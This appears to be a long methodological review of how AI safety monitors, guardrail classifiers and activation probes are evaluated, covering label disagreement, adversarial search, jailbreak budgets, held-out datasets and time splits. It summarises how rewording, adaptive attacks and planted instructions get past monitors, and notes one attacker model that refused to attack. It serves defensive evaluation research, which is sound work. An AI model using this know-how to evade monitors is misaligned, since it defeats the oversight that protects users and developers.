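A majority vote doesn't show why annotators disagreed. If they disagree about a user's request for exploit code, for example, one of them may have misread the request, the policy may not cover recently published vulnerabilities, or they may weigh the defender's needs against the attacker's differently.

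Clearer rules can remove much of the disagreement. In one of the 14 studies, Nakamura and colleagues sharpened the definitions and added guidance for mixed cases, and α among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the students, but two older, smaller ones did worse with the longer instructions. A monitor's measured error rate can therefore change when the developer rewrites the policy, even if the monitor and the conversations stay the same.

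O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, tried to separate a monitor's errors from gaps in the policy, using more than 193,000 decisions by a moderation model at Reddit. A second language model was given the community's rules and assessed whether they could support each decision. It classified about 80% of the moderation model's apparent failures to catch harmful posts as defensible under the written rules. When the second model was given more detailed versions of the same rules, the share of decisions it classified as ambiguous fell by 10.8 percentage points.

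The 80% figure probably makes the monitor look better than it is. The auditing model saw the proposed decision and looked for a justification, which is easier than deciding the case from scratch, and human moderators may have known context that the rules leave out. Still, smaller manual checks have had similar results. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a classifier for harmful prompts and replies, reports a manual review of a sample of the classifier's apparent errors and attributes a substantial share to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels.

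Language models can apply a detailed policy more consistently than people do. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three models given the same written definitions were unanimous more often than three human annotators in all three categories of harm. Some of the annotators' errors were simple, such as filing a conversation under a related category without checking the definition in front of them. The models' agreement doesn't prove that their labels were correct, however, because all three can make the same mistake.

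Some cases will remain contested under any policy, but a developer can report how much they could change the result. Nakamura and colleagues propose computing an average twice, counting every ambiguous text first as negative and then as positive. A developer can likewise compute a monitor's error rate twice, counting every contested case first as correct and then as an error. Suppose a test set has 1,000 conversations, of which 150 are contested, and the monitor gets 20 of the other 850 wrong. Its error rate is between 2% and 17%. If a clearer policy settles 100 of the contested cases and the monitor was wrong on 10 of them, the range narrows to between 3% and 8%.

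## The case for adversarial search

People who want help with something harmful often reword their requests when a monitor blocks them. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of the cyberattack requests in a test set whose requests weren't written to evade it. If each rewording has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The 99% figure is therefore a poor measure of how well the monitor stops someone who keeps rewording their request.

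Adversarial search tests a monitor by having a person or program try to make it fail. Unlike adversarial filtering, it can produce failures that no existing dataset contains.

Monitors often look better against a fixed set of attacks than against an attacker who adapts. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) tested a detector for instructions that attackers plant in the text an agent reads. In one set of results, fixed attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time and adaptive attacks 8.0%. In another, the rates were 3.5% and 8.6%. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that defences that seemed robust have repeatedly failed once attackers could optimise against the version in use.

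The case for adversarial search is strongest for misuse classifiers. It applies to monitors of an AI system's own misbehaviour only if the system tries to avoid detection.

### People who try to fool a model

In adversarial data collection, people try to write examples that a model gets wrong, and the model responds as they work. Some of the earliest work concerned offensive language. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments and asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that it would mark as safe. Workers saw how it classified each message and had two tries to win each of five points. After every round, the researchers retrained the classifier on the offensive messages it had missed, and the next workers had to write messages that both the original and the newest version would miss.

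| Round | Messages that got past | Points won, with two tries each | Expected if the tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3% | 91% | 93% |
| 2 | 31.1% | 51% | 53% |
| 3 | 18.3% | 32% | 33% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − p)², where p is the share of messages that got past. A second try nearly doubled the success rate in round 3.

The improvement depended on the kind of attack. The earlier rounds had used messages without context. When workers could write a reply within a conversation, their average score rose from 1.6 points to 2.89, even though the classifier had gone through another round of training. Such a reply can be harmless on its own but offensive in context.

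In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had 20 trained annotators spend four rounds writing entries to fool an online hate classifier. The share of entries that fooled the current classifier fell from 54.7% to 27.7%. The annotators became more skilled over the rounds, so this drop probably understates how much the classifier improved.

### Search budgets

A program can do the searching too. It proposes changes to a prompt, scores the result, keeps what works and stops after a fixed number of steps or queries. That limit can affect the outcome more than the search method does.

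In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published comparison of two ways to jailbreak a chatbot, whose success rates were 89% and 31%. The 89% came from sampling 392 replies per harmful request and counting a success if the highest-scoring one was harmful. The 31% came from sampling one reply per request. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the two percentages which method is better.

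Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, using settings that made its replies vary widely. The model gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests. A separate study had reported an 88% success rate for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, although it used a different judge of success.

A text monitor usually gives the same prompt the same score every time, so a searcher has to change the wording between attempts. More attempts can still find more misses, but the average miss rate isn't enough to predict how many. Suppose two monitors each miss 1% of attempts. The first has a 1% chance of missing any wording of any request. The second misses every wording of 1% of requests and catches every wording of the rest. After 392 attempts per request, a searcher will have got past the first monitor on 98% of requests and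 the second on 1%.

### What the result means

The result of a search is specific to one searcher, one budget and one version of the monitor. If a team gets past a monitor on 30 of 100 harmful requests, it doesn't follow that 30% of harmful traffic gets past, because most users may try once and give up, while a few may try for weeks. To estimate the real percentage from the result, a developer would need to know how hard and how well real users search.

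A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. If a monitor catches all 59 harmful examples drawn at random, that is good evidence that its miss rate is below 5%, but catching 59 prompts that a searcher chose is not, because they aren't a random sample. A successful search proves that a failure exists, which is enough for a developer who wants to find failures and fix them.

The monitor's version matters because a searcher targets the mistakes of the particular version being attacked. In Dinan and colleagues' third round, workers kept trying messages until the classifier failed, so it had an F1 of 0 on the messages collected. Its predecessor, trained after round 1, had an F1 of 32.1 on the same messages, even though it did worse on the first round's messages (71.8 against 79.0). Phang and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in a public dataset that people had written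 to fool RoBERTa. Most models scored about as well as guessing on it, while RoBERTa scored markedly worse.

### What to report with it

Readers need to know how many people or queries the search used, how many attempts it made per request, and whether one success among many counted. They also need some evidence that the searcher was competent. *ADVERSA* (2026), a very small study, used a language model as the attacker and found that it drifted off its task and sometimes refused to attack. A monitor tested only against that attacker could look stronger than it is.

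What a search finds also depends on the searcher's access to the monitor. *False Floors* (2026) compared a fixed attack with one chosen for each of five models by an attacker who knew which model it faced. The chosen attack cut GPT-5.4's flag rate from 24% to 4%. The other four models' rates didn't change, but three of them were already at zero. An attacker who had to choose a single attack for all five models gained nothing, partly because the fixed attack was already the most successful one available. A report should therefore state what the searcher knew about the monitor. It should also state whether they saw its responses, because seeing a score after each attempt lets a searcher improve a prompt gradually instead of guessing.

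*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* handles this well. Its attacker knows the defence it faces, and the paper identifies the one defence for which an adaptive attack could not be built within the budget.

Finally, someone has to check that the altered examples are still harmful. The easiest way to get a phishing request past a monitor is to remove the harmful part, and the monitor is then right to let it through. Vidgen and colleagues had a second annotator check every entry in their first round, sent 1,011 to experts and discarded 385.

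An automated judge can do this check, but its mistakes change the result. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected success rate as

measured rate = T × α + F × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, T is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and F is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If a search really succeeds on 20% of requests, and T is 90% and F is 15%, the measured rate is 18% + 12% = 30%. Two monitors with the same true rate can look different if the judge makes more mistakes on one of them.

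The requests also have to be harmful before anyone alters them. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that a jailbreak study had labelled as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activities. One was a clear violation, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

### Ten guardrails on public and new prompts

Testing a monitor on newly written prompts takes less work than a search and can still reveal that it has overfit to public ones. Young (2025) compared ten openly available text monitors in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public collections, including 500 harmless chats, and Young wrote the other 145 for the study. The harmful public prompts often were explicit about their purpose or used well-known jailbreaks, while most of the new ones included a plausible professional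 or personal reason for the request.

The table shows the three monitors with the highest overall accuracy and the two with the smallest gaps.

| Monitor | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Gap in points | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 8.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 8.2% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 12.0% |
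| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 35.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 34.3% |

On harmful prompts alone, Qwen3Guard's recall fell from about 90% to between 29% and 36%, depending on how many of the ten new harmless prompts it got right. The harmless prompts therefore don't explain the 57.2-point gap.

Contamination could explain the gap, because some of the public prompts had been online since 2022 or 2023 and may have been in the monitors' training data. Overfitting could also explain it, because a monitor that had never seen these prompts could still have learned little beyond the style of public jailbreaks. Young acknowledges that the results can't separate the two explanations. A developer could try to tell them apart by writing new prompts in the old style. If accuracy stayed high on the new prompts, memorisation would not be the main cause.

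Some of the gap may also come from the labels. Two annotators can agree closely, as Young's did, and still apply a debatable standard. In one of the prompts designed to manipulate the monitor, a customer asks for a late refund because a grandmother has died. Another new prompt asks which household chemicals should never be mixed. A good monitor could reasonably allow both.

Young recommends judging monitors mainly by how well they generalise, but the accuracy gap is a poor measure of generalisation. The two monitors with the smallest gaps wrongly flagged about a third of benign prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught only half of all harmful prompts, so it had less accuracy to lose. A fairer comparison would set every monitor to the same false positive rate and report recall on the new prompts.

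Young wrote the new prompts in styles expected to succeed, but did not refine them against the monitors' responses. An adversarial search would probably have found more failures.

### Narrow coverage

People searching for a model's failures reuse whatever works. Vidgen and colleagues had to ban templates after annotators submitted the same sentence many times with only the targeted group changed. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that a test made of one model's failures can leave out everything the model already does well.

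The best evidence for this objection comes from *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021). The researchers asked crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia passages, and randomly assigned them either to try to fool a model or to write with no model present. Among the held-out questions, 50 of those that fooled BERT began with "when", compared with 148 in an ordinary set of the same size. BERT was probably good at dates, so the writers avoided them.

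Kaushik and colleagues then trained models on equal amounts of each kind of data. RoBERTa did 6 to 10 points better on three other adversarial test sets when trained on the questions that fooled BERT than when trained on ordinary questions. Training on ordinary questions gave better results on 11 of 12 datasets from other sources, and the exception, DROP, was itself adversarial. Although the experiment was about training data, it also matters for testing, because a developer who compared these two versions of RoBERTa on adversarial sets alone would have picked the one that did worse on almost all the other datasets.

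A longer search can reduce the problem. For *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 rounds in which writers wrote statements about ten passages and a model judged whether each statement followed from its passage. They retrained the model after every round, so a weakness stopped working once writers had exploited it heavily. On roughly 1,000 test statements that experts wrote without any model present, training on the adversarial data gave 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary data. Ordinary data was better for the first four rounds, which fits what Kaushik and colleagues found after one round. The expert test used the same ten passages, though, so it doesn't show whether the benefit extends to new material.

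Bowman and Dahl instead suggest holding periodic competitions to compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each system. Every monitor would face its own search under the same budget, so none could score well just because the searchers had targeted another.

### Fixed sets age

A set of successful attacks becomes less useful as a test once developers train on it, because the monitor's scores can keep rising while it stays weak against new attacks. Evaluators therefore need to search again whenever the monitor changes. Old attacks can still reveal whether earlier failures have returned, but they no longer show how hard the monitor is to beat.

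Repeated searching can be slow and expensive. Kaushik and colleagues' study took seven months and cost about $50,000, but it collected more than 150,000 questions. A small round can be much quicker. Wallace and colleagues collected and checked 550 examples for each of three methods in about a day.

### Benign users

A searcher who looks only for missed harm will never report a false alarm, so they will find no failures in a monitor that flags everything. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most published evaluations leave out the false positive rate, and pointed out that a defence that stops 95% of attacks is impractical if it also flags 40% of legitimate behaviour.

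Repairs can make this worse. Dinan and colleagues collected only offensive messages from their workers. After three rounds of retraining, the classifier's recall on the original Wikipedia comments had risen from 81.5% to 86.1%, but its precision had fallen from 85.3% to 71.4%, so it produced about two and a half times as many false alarms on the same comments.

Searchers can also look for false alarms. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators also wrote harmless entries that the classifier would misclassify as hateful, and from the second round on they edited existing entries just enough to reverse the label. On HateCheck, a separate set of tests for hate-speech detectors, the second classifier got 91% of hateful entries right but only 67% of harmless ones, where it did worse than the first classifier. The fourth got 95% of hateful entries and 93% of harmless ones right. Part of that gain may reflect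 overlap, since the annotators had received guidance on some of the weaknesses that HateCheck tests.

An attacker may want false alarms, for example to make a product unusable. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) searched for small changes that make image monitors flag harmless pictures. Llama-Guard-3-Vision flagged none of the originals but between 77% and 99% of the versions altered by the paper's strongest method.

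Even when the search looks only for harmful inputs that the monitor misses, the developer can limit how often benign users are flagged by fixing the threshold first. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) sets false positive limits of 5% and 1% before it measures how many published jailbreaks a detector catches, and states that its attacker does not adapt.

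## The case for holding out whole sources and later periods

The criteria so far select test examples one at a time, but data sources differ in many small ways at once. Customer-service chats and published jailbreaks, for example, differ in length, spelling, formatting, typical openings and their labellers' habits. A monitor can use any combination of these differences to guess the label. No score for single examples captures the whole combination, because someone has to decide what the score measures.

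When a developer holds out an entire source, the test data differs from the training data in every way the sources differ, including ways nobody has noticed. When the developer holds out a later period, the test data reflects whatever has changed since the training data was collected. Both tests also resemble launch, when the monitor starts work on a source it has never trained on, at a later date than anything in its training data.

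### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin tested probes in this way on 105,000 prompts from 17 public datasets. The datasets covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, instructions planted in emails and tool results, and ordinary benign prompts. The procedure, leave-one-dataset-out testing, is simple:

1. Train a probe on every dataset except one.
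2. Test it on the dataset left out.
3. Repeat until each dataset has been left out once.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the probes had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation, which splits the pooled data into five random parts and tests on each in turn. The AUROC was 0.997 on the test sets that come with six of the datasets, but fell to 0.912 on unseen datasets. Across four language models, the drop from cross-validation to unseen datasets ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

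The table shows accuracy for the six datasets that have their own test sets.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy on its ordinary test set | Accuracy with the whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, hijacked instructions and benign prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play and benign prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
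| Enron | Business emails, all benign | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | Attempts to override instructions, and benign prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated contexts and benign prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The gaps range from 1.2 to 25.4 points, and a developer could not have predicted from the ordinary test scores which datasets would have the large gaps. The results also depend on the language model. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions planted in tool results, while probes on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

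The AUROC of 0.912 pools scores from 17 different probes. A score of 0.6 from one probe may mean something different from 0.6 from another, and this alone can lower a pooled AUROC. But the figure also makes the probes look better than they are at a low false-positive rate. When Fomin set the threshold so that the probes flagged 0.4% of prompts in the wholly benign datasets, they caught between 11.5% and 45.8% of attacks, depending on the kind of attack.

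### Recognising the dataset instead of the harm

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so a probe that can tell which dataset a prompt came from can often label it correctly. If every prompt laid out like a Mosscap game is an attack and every prompt laid out like an Enron email is harmless, the probe can classify these prompts by layout alone. A random split leaves these cues in place because each dataset appears in both the training and test sets.

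The cues are easy to find. Fomin trained a classifier to name the source dataset from Llama's activations, and it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for guessing. Accuracy was 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at once, and each ideally corresponds to one concept.

To find features that depend on a particular dataset, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier, wⱼ, with its weight when dataset i is left out, wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾:

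retention rⱼ = the smallest value of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ over all datasets i

Suppose a feature has a weight of 4.0 in the full classifier, 3.6 without Mosscap, 4.2 without Enron and 0.8 without LLMail, a set of attacks planted in emails. The ratios to the full weight are 0.9, 1.05 and 0.2, so its retention is the lowest of these, 0.2. Most of its weight came from LLMail. A negative retention means that removing a dataset switched the feature from pointing towards harm to pointing away from it, or the reverse.

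Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 28% were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, the share would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so they would have looked like good evidence of harm. One of the six lost 97% of its weight when Jayavibhav was left out.

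However, low retention doesn't prove that a feature is spurious, because the feature may detect a real kind of attack that only one dataset contains. Six of the 14 shortcuts traced back to Mosscap, which holds nearly all the password attacks in the collection. A feature that correctly detects attempts to extract a password would also lose its weight if Mosscap were removed.

These 14 features don't explain the drop on unseen datasets either. When Fomin removed them, average AUROC on the mixed datasets only fell from 0.867 to 0.866, probably because other features carried the same information. The wholly harmful and wholly benign datasets can't fully explain the drop, since the average gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both classes.

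### Repairs that failed

Fomin tried seven ways to make the probes generalise better, including training against a second classifier trained to identify the dataset, giving more weight to small datasets or neglected kinds of attack, balancing the classes, and switching off the shortcut features. These methods changed the overall result on unseen datasets by anywhere from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7.

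In the worst of the seven, which is also the most informative, Fomin found the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best identify the dataset and deleted them before training the probe. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to carry information about harm as well, which is unsurprising if one dataset consists of tool results with planted instructions. A developer who removes everything specific to a source will also remove some of the information that helps a probe detect harm.

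### Leaving out a whole category

A developer could instead leave out every dataset in one category of attack. Fomin compared the two tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Category | Accuracy with one dataset left out | Accuracy with the whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Instructions planted in emails, code, tables or tool results | 62.3% | 61.6% |
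| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

For jailbreaks and planted instructions, training on other datasets of the same category added a point or less, so the source seems to matter more than the type of attack. Results within a category also varied widely. The probes caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, and a developer who reported only the category average would hide the low rate on HarmBench.

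Harmful requests are the exception in the table. AdvBench and HarmBench resemble each other closely in Llama's activations, so leaving out only one keeps a very similar dataset in the training data. The 71.1% is therefore probably too high an estimate for requests from a truly new source. Before running this kind of test, it's worth checking which datasets copy from each other or were built the same way, and leaving those out together.

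### Harmful content or familiar phrasing

Leave-one-dataset-out testing measures how much performance drops but gives little evidence of what the probe responds to. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied that more directly in *False Sense of Security*, training each probe on one benign and one harmful dataset.

Accuracy was above 98% on test prompts from the same two datasets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95%, so high accuracy on this test doesn't require recognizing harm. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B trained on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and ForbiddenQuestions caught only 7.5% of HarmBench and 15.2% of AdvBench, neither of which was in its training data. Replacing ForbiddenQuestions with a different harmful dataset raised those rates to 29.0% and 41.7%.

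Some of these probes did far worse than guessing, which suggests they had learned a rule that was usually wrong on the test prompts. The rule may have been based on grammar. If the harmful training prompts are mostly questions and the benign ones mostly instructions, a probe that relies on grammar would label the AdvBench prompt "Suggest methods for obtaining and using firearms illegally" as benign.

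Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should let the new prompts through. They also had GPT-4o reword the harmless versions to remove the original phrasing. The table gives accuracy for a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, with Alpaca as the benign training set.

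| Test prompts | Correct answer | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Harmful | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Harmful words replaced, structure kept | Benign | 20.6% | 21.0% |
| Harmful words replaced, then reworded | Benign | 96.0% | 98.0% |

The probe wrongly flagged about 79% of the harmless prompts that kept the old structure, but 4% or fewer once the structure changed. Across all the models and datasets, the share wrongly flagged in the middle row's test ranged from 63% to 92%. Individual words also misled the probes, which wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process".

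These tests show clearly that the probes relied on phrasing and vocabulary. Wang and colleagues also call the problem inherent to probing, because it persisted across several layers and types of classifier, but the evidence for that is weaker. Phrasing and harm went together in every training set, so the probes were never trained to separate them. The language models themselves classified at least 96.5% of the prompts correctly when asked directly, so they may contain the information a probe would need, given better training data. Harmless prompts phrased like harmful ones would be an obvious addition to that data.

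A developer who uses this test should also reword the harmful prompts. Otherwise, a useless probe that labels everything GPT-4o has reworded as harmless would get an excellent result in the last row of the table.

Training on more sources doesn't fully solve the problem. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together and trained probes for the same model on all the other datasets, the probes caught only 44.6% of harmful requests, not far above the best results from training on two datasets.

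### Text monitors on unseen sources

Text monitors have the same weakness. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* introduces GuardZoo, a collection of nine relabelled safety datasets. The paper holds out two of them, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, entirely for testing. It trains the monitors on 80% of the data in the other seven and uses the remaining 20% as the ordinary test set.

| Monitor | Accuracy, familiar sources | Accuracy, unseen sources | F1, familiar sources | F1, unseen sources |
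|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 89.0% | 81.5% | 91.3 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 89.2% | 83.1% | 91.4 | 46.4 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 88.6% | 83.9% | 90.9 | 65.6 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 88.2% | 84.8% | 90.5 | 66.1 |
| RouteGuard-8B | 89.2% | 87.1% | 91.5 | 66.3 |

RouteGuard, the paper's own system, sends each conversation to one or more specialist monitors. The five F1 scores are within about a point of each other on familiar sources but span 29 points on unseen ones. A developer who tested only on familiar sources would have had no reason to avoid Qwen3Guard-8B.

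The drop in F1 somewhat overstates the decline in performance, because F1 falls when harmful examples become scarcer, even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same. The accuracy and F1 figures together imply that more than half of the ordinary test conversations were harmful, compared with less than a quarter of those from the unseen sources. But they also show that Qwen3Guard-8B's recall fell from at least 90% to at most about 35%, so most of its drop in F1 reflects worse detection.

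Keeping the exact test attacks out of training isn't enough. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) evaluated PIGuard, a small text monitor that looks for planted instructions, on the BIPIA benchmark, which included some attacks from PIGuard's training data. Removing those attacks from the test lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate only from 97.9% to 95.1%, because the remaining attacks came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with different tool outputs and attacks, PIGuard caught 2.1% of attacks.

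Liu also found a case where training on attacks didn't help a monitor detect them once the surrounding text changed. PIGuard's training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks as short prompts. When Liu placed the attacks inside the tool outputs of a simulated shop, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those with attacks it hadn't.

### Training on the past and testing on the future

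A source can also change while its name stays the same. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model to detect jailbreaks using the first month of a ten-month dataset that begins in February 2023, then tested it on the other nine months. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% by the last month, when its false positive rate was 0.1%.

Weekly retraining removed nearly all of this decline. Each week, the current monitor labelled the new prompts and the next version trained on those labels. Recall over the whole test period rose from 95.8% to 99.7%, as high as with true labels. But the method depended on having enough human-labelled data at the start. With one week of it instead of a month, recall was 97.3% at a 0.3% false positive rate, compared with 99.8% when people supplied every label.

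Jailbreaks probably changed faster than this experiment suggests, for three reasons. First, about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the data came from 76 templates. Piet and colleagues used votes on a jailbreak website to simulate which templates people would try each day, and inserted a different harmful request each time, so a template from the first month can return in the tenth. Second, the benign prompts came from WildChat and almost all the jailbreaks came from elsewhere, so a monitor can learn to recognize the source instead of the attack. Third, the monitor's base model, Llama-3.2-3B, came out in 2024, so its training data may have included the later jailbreaks.

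The monitor did much worse on new kinds of attacks. Piet and colleagues tried two automated methods that produce jailbreaks unlike any in the dataset. Even the version retrained weekly caught only 9% of the prompts from one method and 12% from the other.

Splitting data by time can leave the same unit on both sides of the split, as with the repeated templates. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) found that when a set of loan records was split by date, 75% of the loans had records on both sides. It concluded that splitting by time and splitting by unit are separate controls. For a monitor, the units might be users or jailbreak templates. A developer who wants to know how the monitor performs on new ones has to exclude from the later test data any that appear in the earlier data.

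Most evidence on later traffic comes from neighbouring fields. *When Simple Model Just Works* (2025) trained classifiers on one week of network traffic, tested them on the next three, and found that a random split inflated accuracy by at least 3.5%. In malware detection, the date of the split can greatly affect accuracy. *AndroTruth* (2025) reports an Android malware classifier whose accuracy was about 3% when the split fell in 2020 or 2021 and 75.6% when it fell in 2022.

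*Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) calls this temporal luck and recommends averaging over several split dates. When it compared two malware detectors this way, their average scores were close, at 0.72 and 0.70, but the second detector's scores varied more across dates, with a standard deviation of 0.10 against 0.06. A single split date could therefore easily have ranked them in the wrong order.

Most developers can't run such a test on public data. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that most security benchmarks have no usable dates, and that no way of splitting a single snapshot can reveal change over time. A company with its own logs is better able to run the test, provided it records when each conversation took place.

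### Public datasets and real traffic

The main objection to holding out a public dataset is that it still isn't deployment traffic, and may be easier or harder. The choice of dataset can also determine the result. On two unseen datasets, at the same threshold, Fomin's probes wrongly flagged 0.4% of the prompts in Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and 17.4% of the Enron emails.

*Beyond AUROC* shows that a threshold set on one source of prompts can produce a higher false positive rate on another. It set several detectors to flag 5% of benign Dolly prompts, then ran them on benign prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot. One detector, which compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the user prompts, depending on the language model.

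Leaving out a dataset also changes what a probe learns from the rest. Without Enron, most of the emails left in Fomin's collection carry attacks, because LLMail is entirely malicious and BIPIA is 95% malicious. A probe could learn to associate emails with attacks and fail on Enron for that reason, which wouldn't apply to a monitor trained on all the datasets. This may explain part of the 17.4%.

Different labelling rules can have the same effect. Mosscap counts any attempt to obtain the password in its game as an attack, a rule that a monitor trained only on requests for weapons or malware would not have learned. Its errors would then come from the difference in rules and be weak evidence about its ability to detect harm. Labelling rules can't explain the whole problem, however, because GuardZoo's labels all follow one scheme of 15 categories and Qwen3Guard-8B still missed most of the harmful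 conversations from unseen sources. To measure the effect of labelling rules in a particular case, a developer can relabel a sample of the held-out source under the monitor's own policy and score the monitor against both sets of labels.

The choice of source also affects how monitors rank against each other. Liu ranked 15 detectors of planted instructions on three benchmarks by recall at a 1% false positive rate. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.01 between the rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo, and 0.28 between those on AgentDojo and a second benchmark of agents' tool outputs. Rankings by false positive rate agreed more closely between the two agent benchmarks, with a τ of 0.67.

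Horizon-Labs, the detector that led on both agent benchmarks, had no detectable overlap with either in its training data, but it had trained on the same kind of input, structured tool outputs with instructions planted in them. If a developer can't test on deployment traffic, the best source to hold out is probably the one closest to it in format. For a monitor of coding agents, that would be logs from a different coding agent, even if a public collection of jailbreaks is larger and causes a bigger drop in performance.

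## Whether a harder split predicts error on new data

A harder split usually lowers a monitor's score, but the lower score is a useful forecast only if the monitor does about as badly on data the developer hasn't collected yet. Researchers can check this by measuring a system's error on both a hard split and a new sample, meaning separately collected data that users would expect the system to handle. Few have made the comparison, and most of them studied tasks unrelated to safety.

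### Seven language tasks

Søgaard and colleagues made the comparison on seven tasks, deliberately choosing ordinary new samples. For example, they trained a program to label parts of speech using *Wall Street Journal* articles, then tested it on articles from the Xinhua news agency. They trained another to write headlines using news from 1998 to 2003, then tested it on news from 2004.

They chose test sets in three ways: at random, by taking the longest sentences (about 10% of the data), and by aiming for a large Wasserstein distance between the training and test sets. For the third, they put a random example's nearest neighbours in the test set, repeated this with other random examples, and averaged the results over five runs.

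This method produces a test set that is a compact neighbourhood but not necessarily the worst case, because it doesn't search for the region farthest from the rest of the data. Closest-Split, which Züfle and colleagues used on hate speech, is more extreme because it starts from the most remote cluster.

Most of the scores are error reductions, which measure how much of the error of random guessing a system removes:

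error reduction = (p − b) / (1 − b)

Here p is the system's performance and b is the performance of guessing. If guessing is right 50% of the time and the system is right 90% of the time, the error reduction is 0.8. For headlines, the baseline copies the article's first sentence instead of guessing.

| Task | Random split | Longest sentences | Wasserstein split | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
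| Parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Which word a sentence contains | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Whether two words have swapped places | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Quality of a translation (error, so lower is better) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |
| Emoji in tweets | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| News category | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

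Random splits underestimated the error on new data for all seven tasks. Splits that held out the longest sentences underestimated it for five tasks, and Wasserstein splits for four, so even a split designed to be hard often gave too low an estimate.

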